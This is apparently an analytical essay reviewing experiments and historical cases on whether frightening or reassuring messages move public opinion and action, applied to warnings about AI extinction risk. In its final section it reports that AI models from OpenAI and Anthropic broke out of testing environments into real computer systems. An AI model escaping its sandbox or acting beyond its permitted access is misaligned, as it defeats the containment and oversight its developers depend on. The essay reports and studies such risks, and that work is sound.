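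*Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* (MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky, 2022) reports an experiment in which 140 people read either an optimistic article about the environment or a pessimistic one that described its decline as unstoppable. The first group felt more optimistic, and more optimistic people were more likely to give their earnings to a wildlife charity. But only 17 people donated, and no group read a neutral article. The pessimistic article presented action as useless, which is a good reason not to act, so it resembles a claim that AI catastrophe is inevitable more than a frank warning about a danger people can still prevent.

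### Whether people prefer good news

Reassurance would have a natural advantage if people believed good news more readily than bad, and some psychologists think they do. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates her chance of suffering a misfortune, such as a burglary. The experimenter tells her the average risk, and she estimates her own again.

Suppose a woman puts her chance of some bad event at 40 percent, hears that the average is 20 percent, and changes her answer to 25. She has moved 75 percent of the way to the average. For another bad event she says 10 percent, hears 30 percent, and changes her answer to 20, which is half the way. If she moves further after good news than after bad news over many events, researchers say she has an optimistic bias in updating her beliefs. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues reported this pattern in 2011, and many later experiments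 have found it too.

Critics think the method can find optimism where there is none. A woman might believe that 30 percent of people will be burgled but put her own risk at 20 percent because she lives on a quiet street. She then learns that the average is 25 percent. This is good news for her, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate to about 17 percent. But researchers using the method would classify it as bad news, because 25 is higher than 20, and record that she failed to become more worried.

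In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues simulated people who updated their beliefs without bias and showed that the standard method could still make them look optimistic. Jason Burton and colleagues later found a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, which is hard to explain as a preference for good news. Sharot and Neil Garrett replied that the bias survives when experimenters also ask people to estimate the average risk. It is probably safest not to rely on this bias to explain why people are calm about AI.

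*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025) is less open to the objection about personal circumstances, because participants estimated how likely various effects of climate change were and then saw scientists' forecasts for those same effects. In the first study, of 109 people, 43 percent responded more to good news and 48 percent more to bad news, so there was no overall bias. People who responded more to good news did not behave in less environmentally friendly ways.

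In Kube and colleagues' second study, 407 people also reported their behaviour four weeks later. Those who had favoured good news reported doing less for the environment, even after the analysis accounted for their behaviour at the start. The study asked about actions such as turning down the heating, and the effect seems to be small. This result also doesn't show that giving people more good news would make them do less.

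Optimists may also pay less attention to warnings. Beattie (2018) describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes while they read articles presenting both sides of the climate change argument. More optimistic people looked more briefly at the arguments that it was happening, and afterwards they tended to describe the articles as a debate. Most of the less optimistic readers remembered them as being about global warming and its causes. This apparent avoidance started with the reader's temperament rather than with anyone's reassurance. Beattie recommends emphasizing solutions more so that optimists will keep reading.

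In both of the larger AI experiments, the gloomy message changed beliefs more than the cheerful one. One would expect the opposite if people generally believed good news more readily.

### What happened when Britain reassured people about beef

Survey experiments usually last a few minutes, but the British government reassured people about beef for years, and a public inquiry later examined the results.

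In 1986, government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. A scientific working party reported in 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if that was wrong. The government banned human consumption of the offal most likely to carry the disease. But in public, ministers and officials put much more emphasis on the low risk than on the consequences if the scientists were wrong. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The chief medical officer also declared that beef was safe to eat.

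On 20 March 1996, the British government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new human brain disease, variant CJD. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the government hadn't lied, because ministers had believed the risk was remote and had feared an irrational panic. But it judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the announcement came in 1996, people felt betrayed, and the government lost credibility on other risks too. Ministers could have avoided much of this by repeating the scientists' full judgement, which was already fairly reassuring.

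The inquiry also found that officials had failed to convey the possible risk to the people who had to carry out the precautions. In 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses should have cleaned. A worker who thinks a rule exists only to calm the public has little reason to follow it carefully. Reassurance probably did weaken action here, among people whose behavior mattered more than the average voter's. The same thing could happen at an AI company if engineers came to see a safety test as a formality.

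It is less clear how much reassurance lowered the public's demand for action. Some local authorities took beef off school menus in 1990 despite ministers' reassurances, and we can't know how the public would have reacted if Gummer had admitted he was unsure. The case also doesn't show that AI companies' reassurances are false. Governments have reassured people about many things that turned out to be harmless, and those cases rarely lead to inquiries.

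### The AI industry's good news

AI companies have spent heavily on promoting AI's benefits. OpenAI bought its first Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, August 2026) describes a 6,500-word essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the abundance AI would bring. Zuckerberg found it "surprising" that many people developing AI talked so much about doom. Wilkins thinks such executives treat public anger as a trust problem that better messages can fix, and that people are actually angry about data centres and what AI is doing to their lives.

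There is little sign that these campaigns have made Americans like AI more. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, 51 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and 50 percent were in 2025. By August 2026, Pew was reporting that young adults were increasingly wary of it.

These trends can't show that the advertising failed. Opinion might have become even worse without it, and companies have more reason to advertise when the public is turning against them, so advertising and hostility could rise together even if every advertisement helped a little. Many of the advertisements are also meant to sell products. The experiment on AI and energy suggests that good news could make people more willing to pay for a chatbot without doing much to reduce support for regulation.

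A company or a university could find out more by showing the advertisements in some randomly chosen cities and polling people there and elsewhere. Political scientists did something similar with television advertisements for the governor of Texas in 2006. His support rose where the advertisements ran, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

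## Whether frightening messages persuade people or put them off

In the experiments on AI news, gloomy articles changed opinions more than cheerful ones did. But those articles weren't very frightening, and a warning that AI could kill everyone might work differently. Some people would call a legislator, while others would try not to think about it or would decide that the speaker was a crank. Psychologists have been studying both reactions since the early 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat.

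### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why some fear appeals fail. Witte applied the model to environmental and technological dangers such as nuclear reactors in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

According to Witte, people who hear a warning first judge the threat, considering how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems minor or irrelevant, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. When a warning doesn't recommend anything, they rely on what they already believe.

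Frightened people try to control the danger if they think they can do something about it. Someone worried about skin cancer, for example, buys sunscreen. People who feel helpless try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, telling themselves the danger isn't real, or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate them.

Suppose a teacher reads that AI companies may soon build systems nobody can switch off, and that her senator will vote next week on a bill requiring outside safety tests. Her reaction depends on how serious she thinks the danger is and whether she thinks calling her senator would help.

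| | She thinks a call could help | She thinks a call is useless |
|---|---|---|
| **She finds the danger serious** | She calls the senator's office and asks a colleague to call too | She stops reading, tells herself the companies must have it under control, or decides the researchers want attention |
| **She finds the danger far-fetched** | She doesn't call, although it would take only five minutes | She doesn't call and soon forgets the article |

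A stronger warning could be what the teacher needs if she finds the danger far-fetched. But if she is already frightened and thinks calling is useless, it would make her try harder to avoid the subject. She would instead need a reason to think the call matters. A campaigner who knew only that she hadn't called might conclude that she needed a stronger warning in either case.

Witte's example of people ignoring an easy remedy is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but most people ignored the advice because they didn't think they were in danger.

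Witte also describes a "critical point" at which the perceived threat starts to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose the teacher's belief that the phone call would work is 6 out of 10. A warning that raises her sense of the threat from 3 to 5 makes her more likely to call. One that raises it to 8 makes her give up, unless it also convinces her that calling would work. On this account, because extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, people who warn about it have to offer a course of action that their audience strongly believes would work. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect frank warnings to backfire.

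But threat and efficacy have no common unit, so nobody can say in advance where the critical point lies. Whether or not the teacher calls, we can explain the result afterward by concluding that her efficacy did or didn't exceed the threat. That makes the account not much help to someone writing a warning.

Witte's idea of a failed message also fits AI badly. Neighbours of a nuclear reactor who control their fear may deny the risk, ignore it, or "engage in reactance through angry protests." Witte was writing for officials who wanted people to take sensible precautions without panic or outrage. Someone campaigning for AI regulation would count an angry protest as a success. Witte's category of fear control therefore includes reactions that a frank speaker may hope for, as well as reactions, such as denial, that the speaker most wants to avoid.

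The part about efficacy is more useful. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear plants. Only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. The parliamentarian who interrupted Leticia García Martínez to ask what he should do about AI seems to have wanted something similar.

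### What experiments on fear appeals have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate groups of people, with 27,372 participants in total. In each experiment, some participants received a frightening message, while others received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. The researchers then compared the participants' attitudes, intentions and, in some cases, behaviour.

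On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a modest effect but clearly above zero. The typical recipient moved further in that direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

The researchers also looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that people end up further from the recommended attitude or behaviour than if they had received the milder message, and found none. Messages with a statement that people could carry out the recommended response, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. So these statements seem to matter, as Witte expected, but leaving them out didn't generally make frightening messages counterproductive. The comparison is not conclusive, because experiments that included the statements may have differed from the rest in other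 ways.

In 21 of the groups, researchers had tested at least three levels of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level with the middle one and found a difference of −0.05, which is practically nothing. However, the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the most frightening messages could have been noticeably worse or noticeably better. This comparison is probably the most relevant one for someone deciding between "AI poses serious risks" and "AI could kill everyone", but it doesn't show which message would be more persuasive.

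Mentioning death didn't make people reject the message either, but it may have weakened it. In results measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 in the intended direction, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. This somewhat supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people avoid warnings about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, but these were different experiments on different subjects.

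A positive average effect can also hide the people a message alienates. If a warning persuades 20 listeners in every 100 and alienates 5, the average effect is positive, but those 5 may matter a great deal if one of them chairs the relevant committee. Results varied much more between the experiments than chance would explain, and in some groups the messages had the opposite of their intended effect. Health researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, thinks fear appeals work but recommended against using them alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she expected that teaching people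 the skills they need to change their behavior would usually work better.

### Why health choices are a poor guide

More than 80 percent of the 248 groups in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis received a message about health, and only 13 received one about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the margin of error ran from 0.02 to 0.45.

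Most of the health messages recommended something that one person could do alone. A doctor can truthfully tell someone who has had the full course of tetanus vaccinations that she is protected, whatever her neighbours do. Nobody can honestly promise the teacher that her phone call will protect her from AI. A campaigner can say at most that her call might make a tiny difference and that thousands of calls might make a large one, which is much less comforting.

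So an honest AI warning may gain less from a statement about efficacy than a health warning does. If the speaker exaggerated what a phone call achieves, the warning would no longer be honest. It would be better to describe something a group can do and show that the group exists, for example by naming a bill and giving the date of the vote and the number of people who have already called. We don't know whether this would raise the effect of a warning from 0.21 to 0.43, because hardly any of the experiments tested anything like it.

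Political opposition makes the difference between radon and AI larger. Witte quotes the risk consultant Peter Sandman, who pointed out that fixing radon "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and doesn't require government action. Slowing down AI would offend one of the world's richest industries and require action by several governments. A person could be certain she can make a phone call and still have good reason to doubt that the call would work.

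Fear appeals had about twice as much effect on things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, as on things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). If this applies to politics, a frightening message should be better at getting someone to sign a petition than at getting them to organise meetings for a year.

### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison, because nobody can stop it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one approach or, for comparison, to a passage from a literary text. The approach closest to a frank warning was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured four outcomes, and a different approach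 did best on each of the first three.

Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average belief was already about 86, so there wasn't much room to raise it.

Asking people to write a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points out of 100. The letter described what the writer was doing about climate change.

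The gloomy message worked best at making people willing to share information. It made them 12.1 percent more willing to post a fact about climate change on social media, by far the largest effect in the experiment.

Participants could have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. No approach led people to plant more trees than the comparison group did, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to plant fewer.

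In Vlasceanu and colleagues' study, frightening messages increased sharing but reduced tree planting, so campaigners might have drawn opposite lessons if only one of the two had been measured. Hornsey and Fielding found that people who read a gloomy message reported more motivation to act on climate change, but the tree-planting result suggests that people can feel motivated without doing any extra work.

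The fall in tree planting may have had little to do with fear, though. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have been running out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the approaches appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message wasn't one of them. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid descriptions of the climate crisis may have made planting a few trees feel futile. This explanation would fit Witte's account well, but they didn't test it.

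The gloomy message's effect on policy support depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. Among those who started with low or moderate belief, roughly 65 or below on a 100-point scale, it reduced support for climate policies. The frightening message therefore backfired among the people a campaign most needs to win over. Yet it made even sceptics more willing to share the climate fact, though that fact was about eating less meat and dairy, so they weren't necessarily passing on the alarm.

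If the public is passive because hardly anyone talks about AI risk, a message that gets people to share information is valuable even if it has no other effect. But one of the 11 approaches in the same experiment tried to correct pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that few others share one's view, and it had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. Publishing a poll about AI will probably do less to start a cascade than the theory suggests, at least when people see the information once in a survey.

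Experts did not predict these results. In a linked study, academics were better than the public at predicting how Americans' beliefs and policy support would change, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting when compared with simple rules such as "nothing will work." Campaigners who are sure that fear motivates people, or that it paralyses them, may be no better at predicting its effects.

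### Letters from the future

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, also used letters, but their participants read them instead of writing them. The 1,654 participants, all American parents with a child aged 15 or younger, each read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a dry policy report. Others read letters an AI system wrote as a stranger living in 2050, and the rest read letters it wrote as their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

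Letters describing a damaged world increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050, whether the letter came from their own child or a stranger. But neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. The differences from the report were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale. A letter from a parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger, although one would expect it to be the message most likely to make parents act.

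The parents also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a tree-planting charity. Those who had read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margins of error ran from a fall of two points to a rise of nine or ten, so the letters may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

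Powdthavee and colleagues looked for an explanation afterwards and found that parents who had read letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who had read the report. The difference was 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The letters may have raised the threat, by making parents care more about the outcome, and lowered efficacy, by making success seem less achievable. These two effects may have cancelled out. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the explanation is better treated as a good guess than as a finding.

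Dropout may also account for some of the extra empathy. The researchers counted only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 given the report, 515 given a stranger's letters and 480 given their child's. If the three groups began at about the same size, roughly 82 percent of the first group stayed, but only 64 and 59 percent of the other two did. Perhaps the letters took longer to read, or perhaps some parents didn't want to hear from their child in a ruined future. Either way, those who finished the letters may have been unusually caring to begin with.

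Ashkinaze and colleagues had more success when people wrote their own stories about a satellite cyberattack, and writing to a child in the future worked well in the 63-country experiment. Having people write something themselves may have helped, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

The study that most directly compares fear and hope about AI is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a control.

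The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9 percent of the fearful article's readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

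All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. They are too weak to support the claim, in a summary posted below Roniger's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Readers who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article apparently did well because people found it more credible and, after reading it, thought that regulation would work.

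The fearful article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. Readers who felt afraid tended to support a pause, and those who felt hopeful tended to oppose it. This makes sense, because someone who has just read about progress in AI safety has less reason to want a pause. A hopeful tone might therefore help a speaker who wants a regulator, but not one who wants a pause.

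Finally, Roniger asked people whether they intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Both the fearful and the hopeful article increased these intentions slightly. People who felt more fear or more hope also reported stronger intentions, so there was no sign that fear made people want to avoid the subject. She didn't check whether anyone had the conversation.

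The hopeful article told readers that AI could cause a catastrophe and then described what people were doing about it. In Witte's terms, it combined a threat with efficacy. The study is therefore better evidence for adding solutions to a warning than for replacing the warning with reassurance.

A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on AI risk, pointed out a serious weakness in Roniger's experiment. It used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The hopeful one might have been better written, or might have described regulation more clearly. Roniger replied that she had written all three herself to keep them comparable, but agreed that they surely differed in other ways, which was why she had asked people how they felt. But she randomly assigned only the articles, so someone who was already worried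 about AI may have felt more fear and supported a pause because of that existing worry.

Roniger also warned that she had tested too many things without strong hypotheses. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons where no real effect exists, about one will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The results for perceived risk are probably reliable, since every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern. The smaller effects on people's intentions are more doubtful.

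### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with some British. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines.

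The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Even people who had just read about extinction rated those harms as more likely than extinction.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. So the distraction effect is probably absent or small, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines.

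Talk of extinction might still distract newspapers, funders and legislatures from present harms, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses part of this concern by comparing the attention each kind of harm has received, and concludes that attention to present harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction became more common. This is somewhat reassuring, though attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk.

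Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants in their experiments to sign a petition for responsible AI development and asked others about AI policies. Their published article focuses on beliefs and gives no results for either, so we can't tell from it whether people who read about extinction were any more willing to sign.

### The Harvard event

The largest shift in any of these studies came from Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, after which the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin measured the shift themselves and reported it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

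The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent or 60 to 80 percent, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points even if most estimates stay the same. The average at Harvard rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could compare, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

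About 180 people had attended, so these 89 were about half of the audience. Another 40 answered the first survey but not the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would overstate how persuasive it was. The results would understate it if convinced people left early to tell their friends, but this seems less likely.

The audience had also chosen to come, and 93 percent of those surveyed agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about existential risk was 5 percent, a tenth of this audience's initial estimate. But the Harvard question asked people to assume that companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their estimates.

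Most importantly, the study had no control group. The people in the room may have changed their minds because of Soares's argument, because they had spent an hour among other worried people, or because they thought a higher number was the expected answer. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the last problem but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares could have asked more people to sign up than the room could hold, chosen the audience at random, and surveyed the rest as a control group.

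People who had heard less about the subject tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the 10 people who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. People may have been responding to new information, since the experts had presumably heard the arguments already. But the pattern would also fit if newcomers were easier to sway and hadn't heard the best counterarguments.

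The newcomers' reaction may not conflict with the climate experiment, in which the gloomy message backfired among people with low or moderate belief, because knowing little about a danger is different from doubting it. The newcomers at Harvard started with much the same estimates as everyone else in the room, and perhaps no true sceptics came. An hour of conversation with counterarguments is also very different from a gloomy message in a survey.

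### What fear changes, and for how long

Fear appeals most reliably change what people think about a danger. Every AI study here found that perceived risk rose, and the effects on support for regulation or a pause also went in the direction campaigners want. Frightening material also seems to get people talking, or at least saying they will. There is much less evidence about actions that require effort or money.

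Even in health research, fear appeals change behaviour less reliably than they change opinions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (between −0.08 and 0.42). Messages that also stressed how likely the harm was to happen to the listener did change behaviour, with an effect between 0.24 and 0.63. A warning that dwells on how terrible extinction would be, without convincing listeners that it could happen to them, may therefore alarm them without leading them to act.

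*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article checked whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, uptake of tetanus vaccine was the same whether or not health workers' flipcharts included frightening content. If fear didn't make people more likely to get a vaccine that protects them personally, we shouldn't assume that it will make them campaign for AI regulation. But a single null result can't show that fear never helps, and uptake may have depended more on how easily people could reach a clinic.

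None of this shows that fear paralyses people. The clearest harm in these experiments was lower support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change, and the drop in tree planting may have been mostly due to fatigue. A frightening AI message could have a similar effect on people who already think the danger is science fiction, but neither Roniger nor Hoes and Gilardi reported such an effect.

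Researchers have seldom checked how long the effects last. Of the groups for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, about 80 percent were measured within a day. Only 27 were measured more than two weeks later, and the effects in those groups were at least as large as in groups measured on the same day. That is encouraging, but the early and late measurements came from different experiments, and hardly any of the experiments asked people to do something political.

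The AI studies didn't measure effects beyond the survey or the evening of the event. Roniger asked what people planned to do over the next six months but didn't follow up with them. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience as the event ended. A bill to regulate AI can take a year or more to pass, and a senator is unlikely to notice voters' fear if it lasts only a few hours.

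## Whether public fear becomes political pressure

Fear of nuclear war helped produce a mass movement in the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote an appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, between several hundred thousand and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support the freeze and further disarmament. Voters that year approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not.

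Fear certainly contributed to the nuclear freeze movement. Doctors toured the country describing what one bomb would do to the city they were speaking in, and Reagan administration officials alarmed people by talking about how to survive a nuclear war. But Americans had been at least as frightened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and no movement as large followed. By 1982 campaigners also had a demand short enough to print on a ballot, which people could support without trusting the Soviet Union or knowing much about missiles. Churches, doctors' groups and New England town meetings were ready to take it up. In November 1980, when few Americans had heard of the freeze, it won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, including most of those that chose Ronald Reagan for president that day.

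Fear, the simple demand and the existing organisations were all present at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The missile crisis suggests that fear alone isn't enough to create political pressure.

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The broadcast came about as close as possible to giving a whole country the same frank warning at once. William Adams and colleagues polled people before and after it and found hardly any change in their opinions on arms policy. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers were more inclined to do something about nuclear war, though people often don't act on such inclinations. Americans had already been arguing about a nuclear freeze for more than a year, so many viewers had probably made up their minds before they saw the film.

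Reagan saw the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and historians still disagree about why. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the protesters. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign began. The political scientist Beth Fischer points to several alarming events in the autumn of 1983, including the film and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war. Others think the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev mattered most. Several of these explanations could be true at once, since a president who already hated nuclear weapons might find it easier to negotiate when voters wanted him to. But the movement didn't stop Reagan from winning 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported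 the freeze.

### When a politician takes up AI

The freeze campaigners wanted politicians to adopt their cause, but an experiment on AI and jobs suggests that politicians' speeches can make people less willing to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024 and randomly assigned them to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none.

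The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised to do both. The researchers asked participants whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Of the people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much the other groups differed from this group, in percentage points.

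| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

In Battiston and colleagues' study, the pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to intervene, but it had no clear effect on their willingness to sign. The study's conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is therefore too broad.

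The result for the optimistic statement is some of the better evidence that reassurance lowers engagement compared with silence. However, the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by about as much, though it offered little reassurance. Both statements may have done so by making people less sure of what they thought. The fall was concentrated among people who had no clear view of AI and jobs beforehand. More generally, the statements tended to weaken people's existing views, with optimists reacting most to bad news and pessimists to good news.

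A more mundane explanation is fatigue. Everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before going on, and about 41 percent made at least one mistake. Some readers may have lost patience by the time the petitions appeared. Readers of the pessimistic statement also had to answer questions, so if the questions did discourage people from signing, the pessimistic message may have offset that effect.

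The researchers think their results help explain why politicians say so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters in their favour, but these statements drew people towards the middle. The pessimistic statement also didn't raise support for policies such as higher minimum wages or unemployment benefits any more than the optimistic one did, so a party that usually offers those policies would gain little from alarming people. Choosing a side is also hard before anyone knows who will lose from the technology.

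The experiment also shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to action. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements, so nobody knows whether any statement changed what people did. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

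### The warnings of September 2026

The people in that experiment read a fictional politician's statement about jobs, whereas in September 2026 Americans heard about extinction from people who were building AI.

The month's events followed a summer in which, as PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish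 common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would create this kind of common knowledge. Under the threshold model, the list of signers could also encourage people who were waiting for others to act.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to Stanciuc, Coxon claimed that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

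Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day and, according to Fortune (2026), over 150 million by September 10. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read and thought about it. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had made Coxon's claim before in one form or another. The escapes over the summer may have made it easier to believe, and his former colleagues' agreement probably also helped.

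Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". VandeHei and Allen reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than people, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Some people were appalled rather than persuaded. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treated the replies as something close to a threat. Readers who react like that may well want tougher laws for the company, whether or not they trust its forecasts.

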